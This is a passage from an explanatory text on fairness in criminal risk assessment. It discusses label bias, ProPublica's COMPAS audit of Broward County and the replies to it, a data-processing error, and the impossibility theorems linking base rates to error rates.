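| Flagged people with no new arrest | 300 | 228 |
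| Measured base rate | 20% | 32% |
| Measured false positive rate | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| Measured false negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 29% | 46% |

The measured false positive rate is too high in both groups because the records count uncaught reoffenders as people who did not reoffend. The tool flagged 60 percent of these uncaught reoffenders, twice the rate for people who did not reoffend, which raises the measured rate. The distortion is larger in group A, which has 200 uncaught reoffenders, than in group B, which has 80. The measured positive predictive value is too low because many of the people who appear to have been wrongly flagged did reoffend. In this example, it equals the true value multiplied by the share of reoffenders whom the police catch. The measured false negative rate is correct because the reoffenders who were caught are a representative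 sample of all reoffenders.

Heavier policing has made the tool look better for group B, with fewer false positives and more reliable flags. An auditor who trusted the records might also conclude that the tool underestimates risk in group B, since 46 percent of flagged people in that group had a new arrest, compared with 29 percent in group A. Recalibrating the tool to match the records would raise group B's scores relative to group A's, even though the two groups reoffend equally often.

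The same problem affects the argument that fairness rules requiring equal error rates make a tool less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that predicting rearrest accurately is not the same as predicting crime accurately. A rule that makes a tool worse at predicting rearrest might not change how well it predicts crime, or might even improve it.

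That is possible, but it depends on the size and direction of the label bias. In the example, the true false positive rates were equal. To equalise the measured rates, a court would have to flag fewer people in group A or more in group B, which would make the true rates unequal. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and that reliable data exist only on arrests. Surveys of drug use fit that claim fairly well, but for violence they overlook victims' descriptions of their attackers, which do not depend on an arrest.

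### When a flag raises the chance of arrest

The example assumed that flagged and unflagged reoffenders were equally easy to catch. That is unlikely if probation officers supervise flagged people more closely or the police have a list of them. Suppose the police still catch 320 of group B's 400 reoffenders, but catch 90 percent of the flagged ones (216 of 240) and 65 percent of the unflagged ones (104 of 160).

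The measured false positive rate falls from 33.5 to 30 percent, the false negative rate falls from 40 to 32.5 percent, and the positive predictive value rises from 46 to 51 percent. The tool looks better on all three measures, though it flagged exactly the same people. Part of its apparent success comes from the extra attention those people received because they were flagged.

The measured false positive rate now happens to equal the true one. It would be too low if the effect were stronger. If the police caught 95 percent of flagged reoffenders and 57.5 percent of the others, they would still catch 320 in total, but the measured false positive rate would be about 28 percent.

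In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) prove a general rule for how uncaught reoffenders distort a tool's measured error rates. The measured false positive rate is too high if the tool flagged a larger share of uncaught reoffenders than of everyone without an arrest, and too low if it flagged a smaller share. The measured false negative rate is too low if the tool flagged uncaught reoffenders less often than caught ones. They consider this last case likely in practice, since a tool would be better at identifying uncaught reoffenders than caught ones only in unusual circumstances.

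### How much label bias would overturn a finding

Nobody knows exactly how many reoffenders escape arrest, but an auditor can ask how many there would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Fogliato and colleagues assume that a certain share of a group reoffended without being arrested, then calculate the highest and lowest value each error rate could have, depending on who those people were.

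Suppose the auditor learns that 200 of the 800 people in Group A without an arrest did reoffend, but not which ones. If the tool flagged all 200, only 100 of the other 600 people were false positives, a rate of 17 percent. If it flagged none of the 200, then 300 of the other 600 were false positives, a rate of 50 percent. The true rate of 30 percent is within this range, but the auditor cannot narrow the range without knowing more about who escapes arrest.

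Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to the Broward County data on COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records captured every Black reoffender, so the number of uncaught white reoffenders represents the extra number who escape arrest compared with Black reoffenders. If uncaught reoffenders made up 12 percent of white defendants, Black and white defendants would have the same true rate of reoffending.

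Counting the uncaught white reoffenders would widen the racial gaps in error rates in most of the possible scenarios. White defendants had the lower measured false positive rate (23 percent) and the higher false negative rate (48 percent). Reclassifying a flagged white defendant as a reoffender lowers the white false positive rate, and reclassifying an unflagged one raises the white false negative rate, so at least one of the two gaps widens. Even if COMPAS had flagged none of the uncaught reoffenders, the white false positive rate would rise only to about 29 percent, still far below the Black rate, which was almost twice the original white rate. This kind of label bias therefore cannot explain away the gap in false positives that ProPublica found.

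The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is more sensitive to uncaught reoffending. COMPAS could fail one standard test of calibration if 4 percent of white defendants reoffended without being caught, depending on their scores. At 7 percent, it would fail whatever their scores were. It could fail a second test with 20 uncaught reoffenders if they all had a score of 8. That is an extreme case, but when the researchers allowed at most 10 percent of reoffenders at any score to go uncaught, 30 people spread over three scores were still enough. COMPAS may predict arrest equally well for both groups, but these results leave open whether it predicts offending equally well.

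Label bias can also make a risk score look biased when it is not. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006 and tested it on 55,031 of them. White people were rearrested less often than Black people with the same score, so the score seemed to overestimate the risk for white people. That difference could disappear if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders, about 1,000 people, had escaped arrest. In that case, a court that lowered white people's scores to correct the apparent error could introduce a bias.

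These thresholds are useful only alongside evidence of how much label bias exists. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which extends sensitivity analysis to other kinds of bias and reproduces the 2020 formulas by computer, cautions that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. One such assumption is the direction of the bias. It is reasonable to assume that white drug offenders escape arrest more often than Black ones, but data from 16 states suggest the opposite for robbery and assault. An audit of a tool that predicts violent arrests therefore also has to consider that the records may miss more Black reoffenders than white ones.

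## The audit of COMPAS in Broward County

The Broward County data come from a 2016 ProPublica investigation by Angwin and colleagues, which framed the public debate about race and risk scores. They audited COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. Within months, Northpointe and three criminal justice researchers reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

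### How the county used the scores

COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. They cover the person's own conduct, such as fights at school, and their circumstances, such as whether a parent ever went to jail or how many of their friends use illegal drugs. None is about race. Northpointe told Angwin and colleagues that education and employment also affect the score, but kept the exact calculation secret.

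The Broward sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 instead of building another jail, hoping to identify defendants who were low-risk enough to release before trial. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people facing murder or other capital charges, and gave the scores to the judges who decided on release.

It is unclear how much the scores affected those decisions. The judge who oversaw most release hearings told Angwin and colleagues that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. They found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but these people may also have been poorer and less able to pay a bond. A false positive in this audit is therefore someone whose score was too high in hindsight, whether or not they went to jail because of it.

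In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. They estimate that the scores reduced confinement for both Black and white people but widened the gap between them. But they studied sentences, and the sheriff's office told ProPublica that Broward did not use the scores at sentencing. If so, it is hard to see how the scores could have caused the change.

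### Building the data

ProPublica describes its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain scores from the sheriff's office for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, then kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

The reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong, usually because someone had mistyped a name or date. Jail and prison records showed when each person was locked up and therefore unlikely to be arrested again. The reporters used the sheriff's race categories, which list Hispanic people separately from Black and white people.

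ProPublica defined recidivism as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, following Northpointe's description of what the score predicts. The definition covered misdemeanours as minor as driving with an expired licence. It left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing court, and later charges for crimes committed before the person was scored.

To count errors, the reporters also needed a threshold. They treated both medium and high scores as flagged because Northpointe's guide for practitioners said that supervision agencies take more interest in these than in low scores. They took the two-by-two method from a small 2006 study of a different risk tool.

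### What the tables show

The published tables cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Flagged (5 to 10) | Not flagged (1 to 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black defendants** | | | |
| New arrest within two years | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| **White defendants** | | | |
| New arrest within two years | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| No new arrest | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

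Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, which gives false positive rates of 45 and 23 percent. Among people with a new arrest, it failed to flag 532 of 1,901 Black defendants and 461 of 966 white defendants, which gives false negative rates of 28 and 48 percent. Black defendants were therefore more likely than white defendants to be flagged, whether or not they had a new arrest.

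The positive predictive values were much closer. Among flagged defendants, 63 percent of those who were Black (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent of those who were white (505 of 854) had a new arrest. The base rates of new arrest, flagged or not, were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

Among defendants flagged as higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest. The false positive rates differ in the opposite direction, with the higher rate for Black defendants. Angwin and colleagues printed those rates beside the words "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", so a reader could easily think that 45 percent of flagged Black defendants had no new arrest. ProPublica later made this mistake itself, writing that 45 percent of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified.

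### The replies

In a 37-page response, Northpointe argued that COMPAS was unbiased because a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. It called the difference in false positives "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also said the disputed error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice.

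Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a related argument from calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared rearrest rates within each risk category, using ProPublica's file of 5,278 Black and white defendants for whom the reporters had also matched the original charge.

| Percent with a new arrest | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 4) | 29 | 35 |
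| Medium (5 to 7) | 53 | 56 |
| High (8 to 10) | 73 | 75 |

They then tested whether race helped predict a new arrest once the score was known. Before they added the score, the odds of a new arrest were 45 percent higher for Black defendants than for white defendants of the same age and sex. With the score in the model, the difference fell to 9 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds by about 30 percent, with no significant difference between the groups. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. About 70 percent of the time, a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest would have a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one.

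This is good evidence that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, but the same did not hold for men and women. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men rated high risk had a new arrest, compared with 48 percent of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. This is a fair criticism of Broward's choice of tool, but it doesn't weaken the audit much, because the auditors had to test the scores where the county used them.

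Both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for merging the medium and high categories of COMPAS's three-category scale. In the tables by Flores and colleagues, counting only high scores as flags lowers the false positive rate from 42 to 14 percent for Black defendants and from 22 to 5 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate rises to 62 percent for Black defendants and 80 percent for white defendants.

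ProPublica replied that the higher threshold made the disparity starker, because Black defendants without a new arrest were now three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, up from about twice. The ratio did rise, but the gap in percentage points fell from 20 to 9. The disparity appears whether or not the two categories are merged, but its apparent size depends on the threshold and on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference.

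ProPublica conceded that a group with more rearrests would be expected to have more people rated higher risk, but argued that this did not fully explain the ratings. COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants higher risk, while 51 percent had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 35 percent and 39 percent. ProPublica took this to mean that the tool overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants.

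The comparison is weak because the share flagged depends on the threshold. If only high scores had counted, COMPAS would have flagged about 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants in the file Flores and colleagues used. By the same reasoning, it would then have underestimated the risk of both groups.

ProPublica also pointed to the likelihood ratio, which was 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. A higher score was more informative about a white defendant. But ProPublica concluded from this that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, when in its own tables 59 percent of the white defendants and 63 percent of the Black defendants with such scores reoffended. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and those odds started higher for Black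 defendants.

ProPublica's better argument came from the statistician Andrew Gelman, who told the publication that a system might be unbiased from the perspective of the person passing sentence and still be biased from the perspective of a defendant.

By this stage, both sides accepted that Black defendants had higher scores and more new arrests on average, and that flagged defendants in the two groups were rearrested at similar rates. The tables by Flores and colleagues also reproduced the gap in false positives. The two sides disagreed about whether that gap is evidence of bias when a score means the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four research groups had independently shown that equal false positive rates and equally reliable scores conflict when base rates differ.

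### What the regressions show

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after controlling for sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. The figure comes from a logistic regression, a model of how each factor, including race, changes the odds of an outcome.

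The "45 percent more likely" figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest, not to Black defendants in general. The model's coefficients give such a man an 18 percent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 26 percent chance if he is Black. For a similar man with five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 percent, a relative difference of 26 percent, which is smaller but still substantial.

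The regression leaves out most of the topics in the COMPAS questionnaire, including jobs, education, family and friends. If the answers to those questions differ by race, their effect appears in the estimate for race. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that it is difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. The regression shows that age, sex, type of charge and number of prior offences do not explain the whole gap in scores. It can't show which questions produce the rest, or whether those questions help to predict rearrest.

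Controlling for later arrests does not solve unequal base rates either, although ProPublica said that it did. Suppose one man has a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and another has a 20 percent chance, and neither is arrested. Their outcomes are identical in the regression, but an accurate score would rate the first man higher. If more Black defendants resemble the first man on the facts that COMPAS uses, the regression will show a racial gap even if the score estimates everyone's risk correctly. The regression is close to a restatement of the false positive comparison and adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

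Flores and colleagues went too far when they accused ProPublica of getting the regression backwards by using a later arrest to predict an earlier score. ProPublica wanted to know who received high scores, and a model of scores is a reasonable way to find out. Flores and colleagues wanted to know whether a score meant the same thing for both groups, which requires a model of arrests. These are different questions, so both results can be correct.

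ProPublica also modeled the time until a new arrest and used the results to argue that the scores worked differently by race. High-risk white defendants were 3.6 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 3.0. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and Flores and colleagues reasonably objected to drawing a firm conclusion from it in a sample of more than 10,000. A smaller ratio also would not mean that high scores exaggerated the risk for Black defendants. In the table of rearrest rates by category, the rates for Black and white defendants are almost equal among those rated high risk and differ more among those rated low risk.

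### A mistake in the data

Most of these analyses, though not the model of time until a new arrest, used two-year files with a processing error that neither side noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by plotting the dates when people received their scores.

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. The reporters correctly dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. This added 998 people, all of them recidivists, to the two-year file. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

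| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction does not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest and it removes none of those people. The false negative rates changed little because COMPAS had flagged similar shares of the 998 extra people it removes (62 percent) and the other recidivists (63 percent).

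ProPublica's central finding that error rates were unequal therefore still holds. However, it reported that 61 percent of flagged people had a new arrest, and the corrected figure is 52 percent. The corrected data also do not support its claim that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk. The tool flagged about 32 percent of white defendants, and 30 percent of the whole group had a new arrest.

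The correction also weakens Northpointe's case a little, because the gap between the two groups' positive predictive values grows from 4 to 6 percentage points, more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. A gap like this can occur even when scores are calibrated. Flagged Black defendants were rearrested more often than flagged white defendants, so if the flag misled judges about rearrest, they would have slightly underestimated the difference between the groups.

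Flores and colleagues used files with the same error, so the rearrest rates they reported for each category are too high. Because the error inflated the rates for both groups, it does not by itself overturn their finding that the rates were similar. Correcting it raises the ratio between the groups' base rates from 1.3 to 1.4.

### The score for violence

COMPAS also gave each defendant a score for violent reoffending. ProPublica counted new arrests for murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and again treated medium and high scores as flags.

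| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 14% (443 of 3,178) | 9% (206 of 2,265) |
| False positive rate | 38% (1,043 of 2,735) | 18% (380 of 2,059) |
| False negative rate | 38% (170 of 443) | 63% (129 of 206) |
| Positive predictive value | 21% (273 of 1,316) | 17% (77 of 457) |

The violence score shows the same racial pattern as the general score, but its flags are much less reliable. About four in five flagged defendants, Black or white, had no new arrest for violence. In ProPublica's regression, Black defendants were 77 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. For the model's reference defendant, the chance was 17 percent if Black, compared with 10 percent if white.

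Among defendants with high scores, Flores and colleagues found that 47 percent of Black defendants and 38 percent of white defendants had a new violent arrest. Some of the improvement comes from their sample, in which 17 percent of people had such an arrest, compared with 11 percent in ProPublica's table. They found no significant effect of race after controlling for the score and concluded that there was no evidence of bias. But with so few violent arrests, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the nine-point gap among high-scoring defendants is not obviously negligible. According to Barenstein, the violence file has the same processing error as the general one.

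### COMPAS and its data since 2016

Broward officials told ProPublica in December 2016 that they had not changed how they used the scores. It is uncertain whether the county still uses them. *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, found that 22 of 33 county programmes used a risk tool in 2024. Those 22 programmes used ten different tools between them. OPPAGA names nine, none of which is COMPAS, but the unnamed tool could be COMPAS.

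Some agencies elsewhere still use COMPAS. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study for a jail in New Mexico, examines four years of the tool's predictions there. Older documents show wider use in prisons and community supervision. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) describes it as the department's software for assessing risk and needs. In a 2018 handout on the Wisconsin corrections department's website, Northpointe said agencies across the country used its products at every stage from pretrial release to parole.

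Barenstein called the Broward data perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. The data combine a commercial tool's scores with each person's race and later arrests, which agencies seldom publish together. ProPublica released the data and its code for anyone to download. Chouldechova used the data in one of the first papers on conflicting fairness criteria. Programmers can now load them from software packages such as the one in Responsibly's *Demo*, and researchers can compare a new method's results with many earlier ones.

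The data's convenience also helped the processing error spread, because many researchers used the two-year files without checking them. Even a corrected file covers only one county's defendants in 2013 and 2014, under the drug laws and policing of the time. It remains useful for checking how a fairness method behaves when base rates differ, but a court needs its own data to find out how often its risk tool is wrong.

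## Why different base rates produce different error rates

In Broward County, a COMPAS flag was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but the false positive rates were 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. A flag's reliability depends on both the tool's error rates and the base rate. When base rates differ between groups, any imperfect tool that equalises either reliability or error rates will generally leave the other unequal.

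### A formula from the two-by-two table

Chouldechova derived the link between base rates and error rates from the four cells of the table. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. In this group, p × N people have a new arrest. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it makes p × N × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
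2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If the PPV is 60 percent, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of a new arrest, meaning the number of people who are arrested again for each person who is not. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different odds, their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as the odds.

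Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the groups have the base rates in Broward's published data.

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 510 | 390 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 332 | 254 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct) | 221 | 169 |
| People with no new arrest | 490 | 610 |
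| False positive rate | 45% | 28% |

The group with the higher base rate has more correct flags, and its wrong flags increase along with them. It also has fewer people without a new arrest. Both differences raise its false positive rate, which is the share of people without a new arrest who were flagged.

In the actual Broward tables, the three terms are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72 for Black defendants, which gives a false positive rate of 45 percent, and 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52 for white defendants, which gives 23 percent. These results must match the tables because the formula only restates them, but the terms show where the gap comes from. The gap is wider than in the example mainly because COMPAS missed 28 percent of Black defendants with a new arrest and 48 percent of white ones.

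The formula also shows that equal error rates would have made a flag mean different things for the two groups. If COMPAS had made errors among Black defendants at the same rates as among white defendants, 70 percent of flagged Black defendants would have had a new arrest, compared with 59 percent of flagged white defendants. If the PPV had instead stayed at 59 percent for both groups, Chouldechova calculates that a COMPAS score matching the white false positive rate would have failed to flag about 70 percent of Black defendants who had a new arrest.

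Two groups with different base rates can have equal values of all three measures only if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, and no risk score comes close to that. The false positive rate would then be zero in both groups, but the tool could still miss people, as long as its false negative rate was the same in both.

### The theorem about average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, with no threshold. They treat a score as a probability between 0 and 1 and consider three conditions:

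- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome. This is stricter than the calibration discussed so far, which requires only that the groups match. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and would first need converting into probabilities.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

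The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

1. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of people with the outcome.
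2. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The group's overall average is (1 − p) × x + p × y, which by step 1 equals p.
3. Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).
4. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − y is zero.
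5. Then y is 1 and x is 0. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

The equation in step 3 has the same structure as Chouldechova's formula. If the base rates are 51 and 39 percent and people with a new arrest have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, people without one must average 0.42 in the first group and 0.26 in the second.

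Neither exception helps a court much. Perfect prediction would require information that determines in advance who will be arrested. If base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but a judge could not use that score to distinguish between defendants. A more informative score might not meet all three. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates.

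Chouldechova's theorem concerns flags and shows that equal PPVs conflict with equal error rates. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues concerns scores and shows that calibration conflicts with equal average scores. People often summarise both results as "calibration conflicts with equal error rates", which is not quite what either theorem shows. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives an example of a tool that is calibrated and has equal error rates. Group 1 has 40 people with the outcome and 10 without, and group 2 has 10 with and 40 without. The tool flags everyone with the outcome and a fifth of everyone else, so the error rates are the same in both groups. The outcome occurs in 95 percent of flagged people in group 1 (40 of 42) and 56 percent in group 2 (10 of 18). If the tool gives flagged people those figures as their scores and everyone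 else a zero, it is calibrated. The PPVs and average scores still differ between the groups, as the two theorems require. The post adds that this would rarely be possible with real data, since the tool would have to be able to reach the same pair of error rates in both groups.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the conflict to every finite checklist of fairness criteria and recovers the earlier results as the checklist grows. It also shows that when base rates differ, a tool has no predictive power if its inputs carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome.

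### How much room approximate equality leaves

Error rates don't need to match exactly in practice, and Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets the three conditions to within a small relative error, then either the base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect. How close the base rates must be depends on the square root of the error, so a small error permits a much larger gap. By the formula in their proof, an error of 1 percent is compatible with base rates about 10 points apart, and an error of 5 percent with base rates about 32 points apart. In Broward, where the base rates differ by 12 points, the theorem therefore neither rules out a score that comes within 5 percent on all three conditions nor shows that one exists.

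Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that are arithmetically possible for two groups, in steps of one percentage point. When the groups had to match exactly on all three measures, there were 3,640 combinations across all the base rates tested, and all of them required equal base rates. When the groups could differ by up to 10 points on each measure, there were 199,314. When they could differ by up to 5 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

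For base rates of 51 and 39 percent, one such combination is PPVs of 80 and 75 percent, an FNR of 50 percent in both groups, and FPRs of 13 and 11 percent. A tool with those rates would have likelihood ratios of about 3.8 and 4.7, whereas COMPAS had 1.6 and 2.2 at ProPublica's threshold. The combination is arithmetically possible, but the available facts about defendants may not predict reoffending well enough to achieve it. Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, on subjects such as exams, loans and diabetes, for a set of people to flag that would satisfy the tolerances. The search used the known outcomes, so finding a set does not mean that a model could have picked it in advance.

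Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the yes-or-no theorem with an equation for the total amount of inequality. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

score gaps among people with the same outcome + outcome gaps among people with the same score = mean squared error × difference in group share

The gaps on the left are averages that give more weight to outcomes and scores where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error measures how far scores are from outcomes. For Black and white defendants, the last term is the Black share of people with a new arrest minus the Black share of people without one. It is zero when base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows because the left side can be zero only if one of the terms on the right is zero.

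Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for flags, which yields a total of 0.026 on the published Broward tables. Differences in error rates account for 56 percent of that, and differences in how often flagged and unflagged people had a new arrest account for the other 44 percent. So even at the threshold where Northpointe defended COMPAS as equally reliable, a substantial part of the inequality came from differences in how reliable its categories were, especially the low-risk one, in which Black defendants had a new arrest more often than white defendants.

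The equation implies that the total inequality falls as a score becomes more accurate. If the mean squared error halves, so does the total. Individual gaps can still be large when the total is small, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

### One threshold and two distributions of risk

The algebra shows that error rates must differ, and an invented example can illustrate how this happens even when a court treats people alike. In the example, every defendant's score is the correct probability of a new arrest, and the court flags everyone who scores 50 percent or above, whatever their group.

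| Chance of a new arrest | Group A: people | Group A: no new arrest | Group B: people | Group B: no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250 | 200 | 400 | 320 |
| 40% | 250 | 150 | 300 | 180 |
| 60% (flagged) | 250 | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| 80% (flagged) | 250 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |

The base rates are 50 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. The court wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in group A with no new arrest, or 30 percent, and 100 of the 600 in group B, or 17 percent. The false negative rates are 30 and 50 percent, respectively, and the PPVs are 70 and 67 percent. As in Broward, one group's false positive rate is nearly twice the other's and the PPVs are similar, even though the scores are correct and the threshold is the same for everyone.

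The difference arises because some people with an 80 percent chance of a new arrest are not arrested again. Group A has more people above the threshold, so it has more high-risk people who are not arrested again. In group B, most of the people who are not arrested again are low risk.

Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. The margin is the threshold, where a small difference in risk changes the decision. To learn whether a court applies the same standard to both groups, one would compare people at the margin. An error rate instead averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it changes with the distribution of risk even if the standard stays the same. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of these distributions more than the quality of decisions.

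The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical change in policing. Suppose the police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences, bringing 500 more defendants to court, each with a 20 percent chance of a new arrest. The court flags none of them, and 400 are not arrested again. Group A's false positive rate falls from 30 percent (150 of 500) to 17 percent (150 of 900), the same as group B's. The error rates now look fairer, but none of the original defendants is better off and 500 more people have been arrested.

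A tool can have a higher false positive rate for one group without having worse information about that group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* estimated each Broward defendant's risk of a new violent arrest. Given one person who had such an arrest and one who did not, the estimates ranked the first higher 76 percent of the time among Black defendants and 75 percent among white defendants. Yet at a risk threshold of 25 percent, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The paper then deliberately made the estimates for Black defendants worse by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them their average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for Black defendants ranked such pairs correctly 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

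Infra-marginality also affects the PPV, and therefore the success rates researchers use to study police searches. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) give the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. In one group 71 percent of borrowers repay, and in the other 64 percent do. An analyst who saw only the repayment rates would conclude that the bank had set a higher threshold for the first group, even though it used the same threshold for both.

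### When the direction of the gap is predictable

Chouldechova's formula shows that the groups must differ on some measure, but not which group will have the higher false positive rate. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that two conditions together determine which group it will be. The first is that the score is calibrated across the groups and that higher scores mean a higher chance of the outcome. The second is the *monotone likelihood ratio* property, which means that the ratio of one group's numbers to the other's keeps rising with the score. The invented example has this property because group A has 0.6 times as many people as group B at the lowest risk level, then 0.8, 1.25 and 2.5 times as many at successively higher levels.

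If both conditions hold, then at any threshold that flags some people but not everyone, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share flagged, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Its PPV is usually higher and never lower. A calibrated score with a single threshold should therefore not produce equal error rates or exactly equal PPVs. Camp found that COMPAS scores in Broward roughly met both conditions, and all the gaps there, including the small one in PPV, are in the predicted direction.

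Gaebler and Goel found that the property also held approximately for estimated risks in lending, law school admissions and police searches. It can fail when a tool separates high-risk from low-risk people much better in one group than in the other, which makes the direction of the gaps uncertain.

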